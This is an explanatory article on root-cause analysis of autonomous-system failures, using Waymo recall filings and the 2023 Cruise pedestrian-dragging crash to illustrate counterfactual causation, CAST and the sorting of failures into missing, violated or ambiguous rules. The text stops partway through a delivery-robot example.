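# Root-cause analysis of autonomous system failures: missing, violated and ambiguous rules

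## Rules, boundary conditions and root causes

Root-cause analysis is a structured way to find out why something went wrong and how to prevent it from happening again. Engineers use it on spacecraft, power plants and aircraft, and increasingly on autonomous systems, which are machines and programs that act without a person directing each step, such as driverless cars, flight computers and software agents. A pump usually fails because a part broke, but an autonomous system can do harm with every part working if no written rule covers the situation, if the system violates a rule, or if a rule's wording allows two different actions. The international standards body ISO (2022) covers hazards in road vehicles whose electronics have no fault in the usual sense in ISO 21448, which is separate from ISO 26262, an older series that covers malfunctions.

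Diagnosis therefore starts with rules. A rule here is any statement of what the system must or must not do under given conditions, whether it appears in a statute, a requirement, a line of code, training material or a written instruction.

### One rule at five layers

People restate a rule such as "stop at a red light" several times before a driverless car can follow it, and each restatement can lose part of the rule's meaning.

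| Layer | The red-light rule at this layer | What can slip |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic law | A driver facing a steady red signal must stop before the line. | Exceptions sit elsewhere in the law, such as the duty to obey a police officer over the signal. |
| Requirement | No car enters the junction while crossing traffic or pedestrians have the right of way. | Engineers may leave out a situation that the law covers. |
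| Specification | When the cameras report red for the car's own lane, bring the speed to zero before the stop line on the map. | The camera software may misread the lamp, or the map may be out of date. |
| Code or learned behaviour | A programmed instruction sets a stopping point, or a trained neural network produces one. | The code may contain a bug, or the network may have picked up a different pattern. |
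| Action | The brakes slow the car. | Ice or worn brakes may lengthen the stop. |

The step from requirement to specification needs the most care. A requirement describes what people want to be true in the world, but a specification can mention only what the machine senses and controls. A car has no direct access to the color of a traffic light, only pixel values and an estimate computed from them. If low sun washes out the lamp and the camera software classifies the light as green, the car can fully satisfy its specification and still drive into crossing traffic.

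"The car broke the rule" is therefore an incomplete finding until the investigator names the layer. Driverless taxis from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gave a public example in 2025 when they repeatedly drove past school buses with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for such buses, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* notes. The breach is plain at the layer of law, but the design is more complicated. Waymo explained in a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that it had built in features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the filing's explanation that a car yielding to a bus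 could compute that it was in the way and then move off to clear the path.

### The parts of an automated driving system

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task. In the standard vocabulary of the engineering society SAE International, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), this task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Developers commonly divide the work among modules that run in sequence, many times a second.

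*Perception* takes in readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It passes on a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and speed, along with the state of any traffic signals.

*Prediction* adds to that list one or more likely paths for each moving object over the next few seconds, usually with a probability for each path. A pedestrian at the kerb might get one path into the crossing and another along the pavement.

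*Planning* combines the objects, their predicted paths, the map and the route to produce a trajectory, which gives the car's intended position and speed at short intervals over the next few seconds. Most traffic rules take effect at this stage. At a red light, for example, the planner produces a trajectory that stops the car at the line.

*Control* turns the trajectory into commands for steering, brakes and motor, and corrects them as the car drifts from the plan.

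*Remote assistance* is not part of this sequence. When the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, a distant human supplies information or advice, and the ADS continues to drive. In one SAE International example, a car has stopped for a large object in its lane. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person brakes and steers. Because the ADS is still driving during remote assistance, crash investigators have to examine both the advice and what the software did with it.

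Some developers merge several of these modules into one large neural network, which leaves fewer intermediate outputs to inspect. Even with separate modules, the visible failure rarely shows which one is faulty. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a car that fails to stop and hits the vehicle ahead. Perception may have missed the vehicle, or a misconfigured control module may never have sent the signal to brake. Waymo's filing on freeway construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), leaves a similar ambiguity about a real defect. It attributes entry into the zones to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". An engineer would fix a priority error in the planning module and a recognition error in the perception module.

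Errors can also spread from one module to another. If perception reports an obstacle that does not exist, the planner will brake hard, and the braking will look like a planning fault to anyone who starts from the end of the sequence. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool that sorts each module's odd behaviour into four kinds: the source of the fault, an effect passed down from elsewhere, a compensation for another module's error, or an anomaly unrelated to the failure. The earliest anomaly in the recording need not be the source. Studies of past bugs also suggest that failures can involve several modules. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heavy-vehicle software, cites two such studies. Garcia and colleagues classified 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, into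 13 root causes spread from perception to control. Timperley and colleagues studied 221 bugs in robot software and found that failures often spanned several communicating components even when the fix touched a single file.

### Regularities that nobody wrote

Many of these modules are neural networks, which get their behaviour from training. A training program gives the network recorded examples, measures how far its output differs from the recorded output, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference. It repeats this a very large number of times. The procedure does not refer to traffic law, and the network can learn any pattern in the recordings that reduces the difference.

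Suppose a driving network is trained on recordings in which another car was already waiting ahead at nearly every red-light stop. That car's brake lights predict the stop about as well as the signal does, so the network may learn to respond to them instead. It will then appear to obey red lights for months, until it arrives first at a junction or the driver ahead runs the light. Tests drawn from the same recordings would not reveal the fault, because the signal and brake lights appear together there too, and an engineer cannot find it by reading the network's weights like code. The practical test is to remove the car ahead, keep the red light, and see whether the network still stops.

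ISO lists several ways in which a vehicle without faults can become hazardous, including poor robustness to variation in sensor input and unexpected results from decision-making algorithms. It singles out machine learning as an area where these matter. A learned regularity is not a rule in the sense above, because nobody stated it. It explains why the car acted as it did, but the specification is still the standard for judging the action.

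### Why failures gather at edges

A boundary condition is a situation at the edge of what a rule was written for, where a small change alters which action is right or which rule applies. The red-light rule has one whenever the signal turns amber. Take a car at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) with a half-second delay before braking and a specified braking limit of 3 m/s². Its stopping distance is

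d = vt + v²/2a = 6.7 + 29.9 ≈ 36.6 metres.

If the light turns amber when the car is 37 metres from the line, the car should brake. At 36 metres it should drive on, and a three-second amber gives it time to cross the line before red. A one-metre error in the position estimate can therefore reverse the decision at 36.5 metres, though it has no effect at 80. At 40 mph the car needs about 62 metres to stop but travels only 54 metres during the amber. If it is 58 metres from the line when the light changes, it can neither stop within its braking limit nor reach the line before red, so the specification needs another clause for this case.

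Some boundaries apply to the system as a whole. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that developers designed a system to operate in. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle confined to a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The limits are often less clear. In another SAE example, a highway system that needs visible lane lines reaches a stretch where they have faded. It can briefly rely on its map and the vehicle ahead, and it requests a human takeover only if the gap is longer. The automated driving system itself determines when conditions have changed enough to require this, so the software whose fitness is in doubt also determines whether the car is still inside its domain. Most boundary conditions, including the amber light, lie well within the domain.

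Failures cluster at several kinds of boundaries. *Thresholds* are the simplest, for the reason the amber light shows. A Waymo filing of May 2026, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes a defect, limited to higher-speed roads, in which cars might slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that could be impassable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. As an interim measure, Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain. NHTSA recorded that all affected vehicles had tighter weather limits and updated maps by 20 April 2026, with the permanent remedy still in development.

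*Rare combinations* are harder to foresee. Twenty yes-or-no conditions (rain, dusk, roadworks, a parked lorry and so on) yield 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and few teams will have written a rule with each triple in mind. If three independent conditions each hold on one mile in a hundred, all three coincide on one mile in a million. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, so it would meet such a coincidence about twice a week. NHTSA used similar reasoning when it judged, from that mileage and one reported incident in Atlanta, that earlier incidents were highly likely.

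*Transitions between modes* add the problem of deciding which rules apply. When an ADS leaves its domain or has a failure, something must take over the driving or bring the car to a safe stop, which SAE International calls the fallback. Its standard treats driving and fallback as separate functions, and a system may be able to perform only one of them. Transitions also occur in ordinary traffic. Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 after a collision. By its account in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A rule that an officer's directions override the traffic signal does not specify which to follow once the car can no longer see the officer.

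Testing partly explains the clustering. Developers find and remove failures in common situations before release, so the remaining failures tend to occur in situations they rarely tested.

### Immediate causes, contributing factors and root causes

After finding the edge, an investigator still has to explain the failure. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) defines terms that apply well to software. The immediate cause, which NASA calls the proximate cause, is the event or condition just before the bad outcome that directly produced it and whose removal would have prevented it. A root cause is an earlier factor, typically organisational, that created the immediate cause and whose removal would also have prevented the outcome. A contributing factor may have helped produce the outcome, but removing it alone would not have prevented it.

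NASA gives the example of a room that goes dark. The immediate cause is a blown fuse, which blew because a wire short-circuited, which happened because the maintenance budget was too small to keep the wiring in order. Replacing the fuse restores the light, and repairing the wire keeps that fuse from blowing again, but neither protects other circuits that have been neglected in the same way. To decide what belongs in the chain, the analyst asks whether correcting each item would have prevented the outcome, and rules it out as a cause if not. In another example, which NASA uses to show how to draw a timeline, a driver swerves to avoid a dog on a wet road and goes through a guardrail into a tree. The wet road was a cause if the car would have stayed on a dry road, and a contributing factor if it would have left the road anyway.

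The same questions apply to the school bus incidents. NHTSA reported that in Atlanta the car first stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of the bus, passing close to students who were getting off. The immediate cause was that the car started moving again while the bus's signals were active. In its general account of such incidents, Waymo attributes them to the feature that makes its cars clear the way for priority vehicles. An analyst following NASA's method would then ask how that feature passed design review and testing when it could override the stop.

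Practitioners disagree about how many root causes to expect. *Assessment And Reporting Guidance*, a US Department of Energy guide, has the analyst select one direct cause, one root cause and up to three contributing causes, and warns that the root cause must explain the direct cause, not merely repeat it. NASA usually expects several root causes. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, which applies aviation practice to computer security, prefers to drop the term because aviation has engineered out single points of failure, so its accidents result from a series of contributing factors. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, since *Learning from Cyber Incidents* allows that correcting a single contributing factor might sometimes have prevented the harm, and NASA would call such a factor a cause. NASA's position suits autonomous systems better than a search for one root cause, because a single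 failure can involve a gap in the specification, a perception error and a test programme that missed both.

NASA has analysts keep asking why until they reach organisational factors or a problem the organisation cannot correct, or until they run out of data. It labels a cause "probable" when the evidence favours it but does not establish it.

### Three verdicts

Within that chain, the engineer who has to change the system needs to know how its rules applied to the event. A *missing rule* means the specification prescribed nothing for the situation. A *violated rule* means the specification clearly prescribed one action and the system took another. An *ambiguous rule* means two reasonable readings of the specification prescribed different actions. Harm can also follow when a system obeys a clear rule, often because the rule lacks a necessary exception.

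Existing standards use broader categories. ISO distinguishes an "insufficiency of specification", with the example of an uncommon road sign that the specification does not include, from a "performance insufficiency", such as a sensor with too short a range. The road sign example is a missing rule, but the first term covers any specification that contributes to hazardous behaviour, so it would also include an ambiguous or plainly mistaken rule.

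Distinguishing between missing, violated and ambiguous rules matters because each needs a different repair. If a rule is missing, someone has to decide what the system should do and write it down. If the system violated a rule, the rule can stay as written, and engineers need to fix the sensor, code or training that caused the violation. If a rule is ambiguous, someone has to reword it so that it has only one reading, then check that the software implements that reading. A wrong diagnosis can waste the repair. For example, a new rule about flooded roads does not help a car whose cameras cannot detect the water.

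In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo's school-bus update had worked, because most of the violations came after the company declared the update complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that the agency will assess the remedy and determine what caused the later incidents. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

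## How investigators reconstruct what the system did and why

To find out what caused the later school bus violations, NHTSA has to establish what each car sensed, what its software computed, and what the car did. Driverless cars record much of this, so investigators usually have more evidence than police have after an ordinary crash. However, some of the data is easily lost, and investigators can easily misread much of it.

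One of the fullest public reconstructions is of a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise commissioned two investigations and filed both with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company knew and what it told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Large parts of Exponent's report are redacted. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the two timelines and drew harsher conclusions from the same facts. He advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

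### Preserving the evidence

Investigators first copy the logs and note the exact version of everything that affects the car's decisions: the software release, the trained networks, the map and the sensor calibration. The version mattered in Waymo's school bus recall. According to the NHTSA filing, the features behind the defect already existed, but the behaviour appeared only with the 20 August 2025 release, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. So an engineer who re-ran a September incident on July's software would probably have found nothing wrong.

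In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter about the school buses, NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version in each incident, the time the car requested remote assistance, and video of any assistance. For crashes, it wanted footage from 30 seconds before contact until the car reached a stable stop.

Cruise's first clips of its own crash ended too early to show the car dragging the pedestrian. The company had a 14-second video of the impact within minutes, and the press release it posted at 12:53 a.m. did not mention any dragging. The car held a 45-second recording from nine cameras, but Cruise could not download it until police let the car leave the scene. That recording was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the company's system alerted nobody until the rest of the data had finished uploading at 6:28. An engineer had already worked out from remote-assistance data, at 3:45, that the car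 had moved with the pedestrian underneath.

Investigators can also lose access to human witnesses. One remote assistance operator had seen the pedestrian land on the car's hood and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car already pulling over. Cruise interviewed them only on 10 and 12 October. Quinn Emanuel learned of them only after Cruise's mass layoffs in December, and by then one declined an interview and the other did not reply. Koopman adds that the reports mention no systematic effort to preserve the vehicle's configuration or the communication logs, beyond a download from the car.

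### Putting the records on one clock

Cameras, lidar, brakes and the remote assistance centre may each timestamp their data with a different clock. Small offsets between these clocks matter because a car at 18.4 mph covers 0.8 metres in a tenth of a second, and the Cruise car stood still for only a twentieth of a second before it moved again.

Exponent set time zero at the first contact between the taxi and the pedestrian. It gave most times to the nearest tenth of a second, and to the nearest hundredth within two seconds of the impact. But its report is inconsistent about when the Nissan's brake lights came on. According to the summary, they came on 0.1 seconds after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, but according to the detailed account, it was 0.1 seconds after she separated from the Nissan, about 1.7 seconds later. The lights could therefore have given the taxi either nearly three seconds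 of warning before it hit her or about one.

With the records aligned, investigators can compare what happened with what the software computed at the time.

| Seconds from contact | What happened | What the ADS computed |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The pedestrian was crossing in front of the Nissan. | Their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but the planner considered only conflicts with the taxi's own path. |
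| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. | Neither she nor the Nissan would enter the taxi's path. |
| −0.78 | She landed in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. | Tracking of her had become intermittent. |
| −0.25 | The taxi was travelling at 19.1 mph. | Something occupied the space ahead, so it should brake and steer. |
| 0 | The front bumper hit her. | The impact was on the side. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stopped in the outermost lane with her beneath it. | This was not an acceptable place to stop. |
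| 3.8 | Her body resisted the taxi's motion. | A wheel was slipping. |
| 5.8 | The taxi was still moving. | Wheel rotation was abnormal, so it should stop. |
| 8.8 | The taxi came to rest with a rear wheel on her legs. | It was tracking no pedestrian. |

If the system's record of the scene matches what was actually there and the car still acts badly, the fault probably lies in prediction or planning. If they differ, the investigator looks at perception, the map or the collision sensors. The comparison also guards against hindsight bias, because people who have watched the video know where the pedestrian was and easily assume that the planner had the same information.

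### Replaying the event

In a replay, engineers run the recorded sensor data through the same software again. They first change nothing, to check that the software makes the decisions in the log. If it does, they can correct one thing, such as the position of a tracked object, and see whether the decision changes. They make one change at a time because if they made two and the failure disappeared, they couldn't tell which one mattered.

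A recording can be used to test altered software only as long as the car behaves as it did on the day. Once the altered software brakes earlier, the recorded images show the street from places the car would not have reached. From then on, a simulator has to generate new sensor data and make assumptions about how other people would have reacted. In the Cruise crash, the pedestrian's fall did not depend on the taxi, so a simulator could plausibly slow the taxi down and leave everything else unchanged until contact. After contact, her position depended on the taxi's speed and angle, so a simulation would be much less reliable. Exponent's engineers went through the recorded perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame in a visualisation tool and calculated stopping distances separately. Their published account does not describe re-running the driving software.

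Replay also depends on the software being deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Driving software often isn't deterministic, because its modules run in parallel. Messages can arrive in a different order on each run, and a late one may miss its cycle. Arithmetic on graphics chips can vary too, because the order of additions can change between runs and computers round after each step. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order changes the sixteenth decimal place, which is enough to move a borderline score across a threshold.

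Suppose an unchanged replay reproduces a crash only half the time. An engineer who runs it once as recorded and once with a useless fix will see a crash followed by a safe run one time in four, and may conclude that the fix worked. With software like this, investigators have to compare failure rates over many runs with and without the fix.

Gaps in the logs limit what engineers can learn from a replay. If the raw sensor data are gone but the list of detected objects survives, they can test the planner but cannot re-run perception. Without the list of objects, they may be unable to tell whether the car missed an obstacle or detected it and gave it too little weight. If the record of the remote assistance session is missing, they cannot tell whether the advice was bad or the software mishandled good advice.

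### The counterfactual test

The reasoning behind these experiments comes from philosophy. In 1973 David Lewis proposed that one event is a causal factor in another if the second does not happen in the possible worlds most like ours where the first does not happen. An analyst applying this test therefore changes as little else as possible. RVS, computer scientist Peter Ladkin's research group at Bielefeld University, notes that Lewis credited the idea to David Hume.

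Ladkin made a counterfactual test the core of Why-Because Analysis, a method used mainly for air, rail and sea accidents. The analyst defines the accident and lists candidate factors, then takes pairs of items and asks whether the later one could still have happened without the earlier one. If it could not, the analyst draws an arrow between them. The result is a graph with the accident at one end, in which no chain of arrows leads back to its own start. The analyst then checks whether the causes shown for each event were together enough to produce it. If they were not, the graph is missing at least one cause.

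Checking every pair would be slow, since 30 factors make 870 ordered pairs. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, a worked aviation case, puts the practical number of checks at two to ten times the number of factors, or 60 to 300 here, because engineering judgement rules out the rest. Such checking can expose gaps in official findings. Ladkin and Loer, in *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, analysed the official "probable cause" of the 1979 DC-10 crash in Chicago and found that it omitted a factor given in the body of the same report. They argue that the omission affected public discussion of the accident.

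### When two causes each suffice

The simple test breaks down when two faults occur together and either would have been enough. Suppose a car's camera misses a pedestrian and, in the same second, a software fault would have blocked any command to brake. Write C = 1 for the missed detection, M = 1 for the blocked command and K = 1 for the crash. The crash happens if either fault is present:

K = C or M.

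If only the camera is repaired (C = 0), the car still crashes because of the command fault (M = 1). If only the command fault is repaired (M = 0), the car still crashes because of the camera fault (C = 1). Under this test, neither fault counts as a cause, so an engineer who trusted it would fix neither.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the definition by letting the analyst change other circumstances before applying the test. In simplified form, C = 1 is a cause of the crash if, under some setting of the other variables, the crash still happens with C = 1 but does not happen with C = 0. When the analyst sets M = 0, the car crashes with the missed detection and stops without it, so the missed detection is a cause. Reversing the roles shows that the blocked command is a cause too. The full definition limits which settings the analyst may use, because otherwise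 factors that played no part could count as causes.

Halpern later proposed a stricter version that lets the analyst hold other variables only at their actual values. Under that version, the two faults together are the cause. An engineer would repair both in either case. If a failure persists after one part is repaired, that part may still have contributed to it, so investigators have to try some changes in pairs. Thirty factors make 435 pairs, which is one reason researchers have built software to automate the search.

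### The Cruise crash, link by link

The taxi did two separate kinds of harm, the impact and the dragging, and the test gives different answers for each.

The Cruise taxi would not have hit the pedestrian if the Nissan had not hit her first. Quinn Emanuel put this point at the front of its account. Koopman calls it narrowly true, but objects that other people's mistakes are part of driving and that blaming the Nissan gives Cruise nothing to fix.

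Koopman's own candidate is the taxi's acceleration from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian crossed its lane. The taxi sped up because its software predicted that she would be clear in time. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California law, which he reads as requiring drivers to slow for anyone in a crosswalk. But the passage he quotes also allows other action that protects the pedestrian.

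The published speeds allow a rough test of whether a slower approach would have prevented the collision. Had the taxi held 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres from her when she landed, instead of 6.55. It would have travelled about three metres in the half-second the software took to send a brake command, leaving about ten metres to stop. That would have been more than enough, since Exponent calculated that an immediate command could have stopped the taxi within 6.55 metres from 18.4 mph. But this assumes that the software would have reacted as quickly to a more distant object. It actually predicted a collision only 0.41 seconds before contact, and if it brakes only when an impact is that close, a slower approach would have made the impact gentler without preventing it.

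The delay in braking passes the test more clearly. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided the pedestrian if the software had sent a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed. The software sent it 0.25 seconds before contact, which reduced the impact speed by only 0.5 mph. Exponent still concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with its own figures, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, which left the software about two seconds to respond in time. The redacted pages may contain a reason.

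Exponent also compared the taxi with a human driver, who would have needed 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to her landing in the lane and more than a second after that to stop. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps shifting the standard, treating the taxi as a highly capable machine when it accelerates towards a pedestrian and as an ordinary driver when it fails to brake in time.

The taxi dragged the pedestrian because its software misjudged where it had hit her, an error Exponent named the root cause of the movement. The collision software locates an impact by looking up where the tracker last placed the object. Just before contact, the lidars could see only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. Cruise's design prescribed an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for this one it prescribed a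 less severe response, moving to the outermost lane before stopping. If the software had classified the impact correctly, the taxi would have stayed where it was.

It also found that the taxi's error about her position contributed to the dragging, but that its failure to keep recognising her as a person did not. The collision software treats every object that is not a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian, so the right label would have produced the same response.

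The taxi had already stopped in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the instruction, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and moved the car on. Exponent called the map error a contributing factor. NASA defines a contributing factor as one whose removal alone would not have prevented the outcome, but by Exponent's account a correct map would have kept the taxi still. By the counterfactual test, the map error is therefore as much a cause as the misclassified impact. But correcting the collision software would protect people wherever the fleet drives, whereas correcting the map would protect them only at one kerb in San Francisco.

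Exponent did not review Cruise's overall safety systems, so it took the taxi's design as given and examined whether the software had followed it correctly. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman examines whether the design itself was acceptable. He points out that the taxi requested remote assistance but was designed to move without waiting for an answer. Operators were connected within five seconds. If the design had required their approval, the dragging would very probably not have happened, provided they kept the car still. Koopman suspects that Cruise chose the quick pull-over because the city had complained about taxis blocking traffic, but the public documents give no reason beyond the aim of reaching a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

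A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, giving the system a last chance to recognize her, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because her body caused wheel slip. Otherwise, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

### The case against a single root cause

The counterfactual test shows whether a factor made a difference, but not how far back an investigation should go. Exponent wrote that it could not assign a single root cause to the crash as a whole, but it named one for the movement afterwards. Some safety researchers would reject even that. In *The Field Guide* (2017), his book on human error, Sidney Dekker argues that accidents have no root or primary cause, because several factors are each necessary and are sufficient only together. The map error and the misclassified impact fit that description well.

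Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer whose *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) applies systems thinking to accidents, objects on more practical grounds that investigators who look for one root cause tend to stop at an operator's error or a technical fault and overlook management and organisational causes. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides on her method, calls this "root cause seduction". Naming a root cause gives an illusion of control, and the organisation then fixes symptoms and has the same accident again.

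In CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), the analyst starts with the loss and the hazard that led to it, and writes down the safety constraints that should have prevented it. The analyst then maps everyone and everything that was supposed to enforce those constraints, from the software up through engineers and managers to regulators, including the instructions that pass down and the information that comes back up. For each part, the analyst asks what it did or failed to do, and why that seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, the analyst looks for weaknesses that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or commercial pressure, and recommends changes.

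An analyst applying the method to Cruise would put the collision software near the bottom of the diagram. Higher up, the analyst would examine who approved a pull-over without human confirmation, what pressure they were under, and why the remote operators' knowledge did not reach the people handling the crisis, who at first classed the crash as minor. The public investigations cover these higher levels poorly. Exponent excluded Cruise's safety culture, and Quinn Emanuel excluded Cruise's safety processes. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, observes that the Quinn Emanuel report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

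The reply to Leveson is that someone still has to change something specific. A programmer can't work out which code to edit from "improve communication", and engineers can't test a change in safety culture by replaying a crash. In its recall, Cruise described the defect as a collision detection subsystem that could make the car pull over when it should stay put, and the remedy as an update to that subsystem. Engineers can test such an update against the recorded crash.

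But the same recall supports Leveson's objection. NHTSA had been investigating whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians generally, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Cruise said its recall was about how the cars behaved after a collision, which leaves out the acceleration towards the crosswalk. The repair requires a named technical cause, but that is a poor place to end the investigation. An analyst can combine the two approaches by using the counterfactual test to find the part that must change now, and CAST to find out why the organisation built and approved it.

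### What recall filings leave out

The Cruise documents are unusual, because the main public source for most defects in driverless cars is the recall filing. The standard form has a field headed "Description of the cause", which Waymo left empty in its filings on school buses (25E084), flooded roads (26E026) and freeway construction zones (26E035). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), on collisions with gates and chains, has "NR", for "not reported", in that field.

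Other fields in the filings supply part of the answer. The school bus filing is the most informative because its defect description explains the mechanism and identifies the release that triggered it. The filing on gates and chains attributes the collisions to how the car detected the object or how it responded, without specifying which. The description of the flooding defect at NHTSA is one sentence that states what the car does but not why.

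NHTSA can demand far more. In its letter about the school buses, it asked Waymo for the causal factors and failure mechanisms, and for video synchronised with the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. The school bus filing describes the mechanism briefly but includes no such video. The construction zone filing at NHTSA records that in May 2026 Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address "the root causes". Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June and submitted the filing a week later, but left the cause field empty.

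## How a failure is sorted into missing, violated or ambiguous

A causal account identifies which part caused the failure, but not whether a rule covered that part's behaviour. For example, Exponent traced the Cruise dragging to the car's error about where the impact occurred, but that doesn't establish whether the car broke its rule about pulling over or followed a bad one. To determine that, an analyst has to compare what people wanted with what the designers told the machine to do and what they assumed about the world.

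### What a specification has to guarantee

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, worked out how these fit together in the 1990s. In symbols,

W, S ⊢ R.

The formula W, S ⊢ R means that the requirement R can be deduced from the domain knowledge W and the specification S alone. Domain knowledge consists of facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses E, for "environment", instead of W. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), a set of university lecture slides, uses D and calls the relation the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. Separately, the machine as built must satisfy S.

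Godfrey and colleagues give the example of a level crossing. The requirement is that the gate is down whenever a train is in the crossing, and the specification is to lower the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. This works only if the gate takes no more than 10 seconds to come down and trains travel slower than 20 metres per second. A train at 25 metres per second arrives after eight seconds, while the gate is still moving, so the requirement fails even though the controller followed its specification.

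When R fails, at least one of three things has gone wrong: a fact in W was false, S was too weak to secure R even with W true, or the machine did not satisfy S. Jackson is mainly interested in failures where the software meets its specification. He attributes them to requirements that engineers failed to identify correctly, expressed imprecisely, or based on faulty reasoning about the environment. These are close to missing, ambiguous and wrong rules, although he is describing errors in requirements, not sorting accidents.

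False assumptions are easy to overlook because the reasoning built on them can be sound. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde describes an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that it rises only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioning starts, the engine speeds up, and the brake releases although the driver does not want to move. He suggests that a similar false assumption, that an aircraft's wheels always turn when it is moving along the runway, may have led to an Airbus A320 accident on a wet runway in Warsaw.

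### Four questions, in order

Jackson requires that a specification be reducible to clauses of two forms: "whenever *c* is true, cause *e* within time *t*" and "whenever *c* is true, do not permit *e*". The machine must be able to evaluate *c* from what it has sensed and done so far, and it must control *e*. An analyst can check each verdict against the text of clauses written this way. The order below combines Jackson's clause forms with the W, S, R relation, but neither he nor Zave published it as a procedure.

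1. *Did S prescribe anything here?* The analyst looks for a clause whose condition was true on at least one reasonable reading. If there is none, the rule was missing.
2. *Did reasonable readings of S prescribe different actions?* If they did, the rule was ambiguous.
3. *Did the system depart from the one clear reading?* If it did, it violated the rule.
4. *Did the system comply, and R still fail?* Then the rule was wrong, and the analyst looks for the false assumption or the gap in the reasoning.

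The analyst has to check for ambiguity before violation, because a violation is a departure from S, and there is no single S until the analyst has settled the reading. Suppose a sentence has two readings, S₁ and S₂, and only S₁ guarantees the requirement. If the programmer built S₂, the machine broke the rule under the first reading but obeyed a wrong rule under the second. An analyst who checks for violation first has to pick a reading, and after an accident it is tempting to pick the one that would have prevented it. The analyst then records the ambiguous rule as a programming error. Someone corrects the code but not the sentence, so the next supplier to read it may build S₂ again.

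The order has one exception. If the machine did something that no reasonable reading of an ambiguous rule allows, it violated the rule. For example, it may have sped up when one reading required a stop and the other a steady speed. In such a case the analyst should record both defects, because correcting the behaviour leaves the wording unclear.

### A delivery robot and three pedestrians

Take a delivery robot that travels along a pavement at 0.5 metres per second. It needs half a second to react and then brakes at 1 m/s², so it stops in one second and rolls 0.375 metres in that time. The requirement is that the robot is standing still before anyone touches it. The specification is that it must stop when a person is "within 2 m". If someone walks straight towards it at *v* metres per second, the gap in front of the bumper when the robot decides to stop must be at least

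g = 0.375 + *v* × 1 second.

A 2-metre gap is enough if people approach at no more than about 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. The designers have therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that nobody will approach faster. The robot's front bumper is 0.3 metres ahead of its centre.

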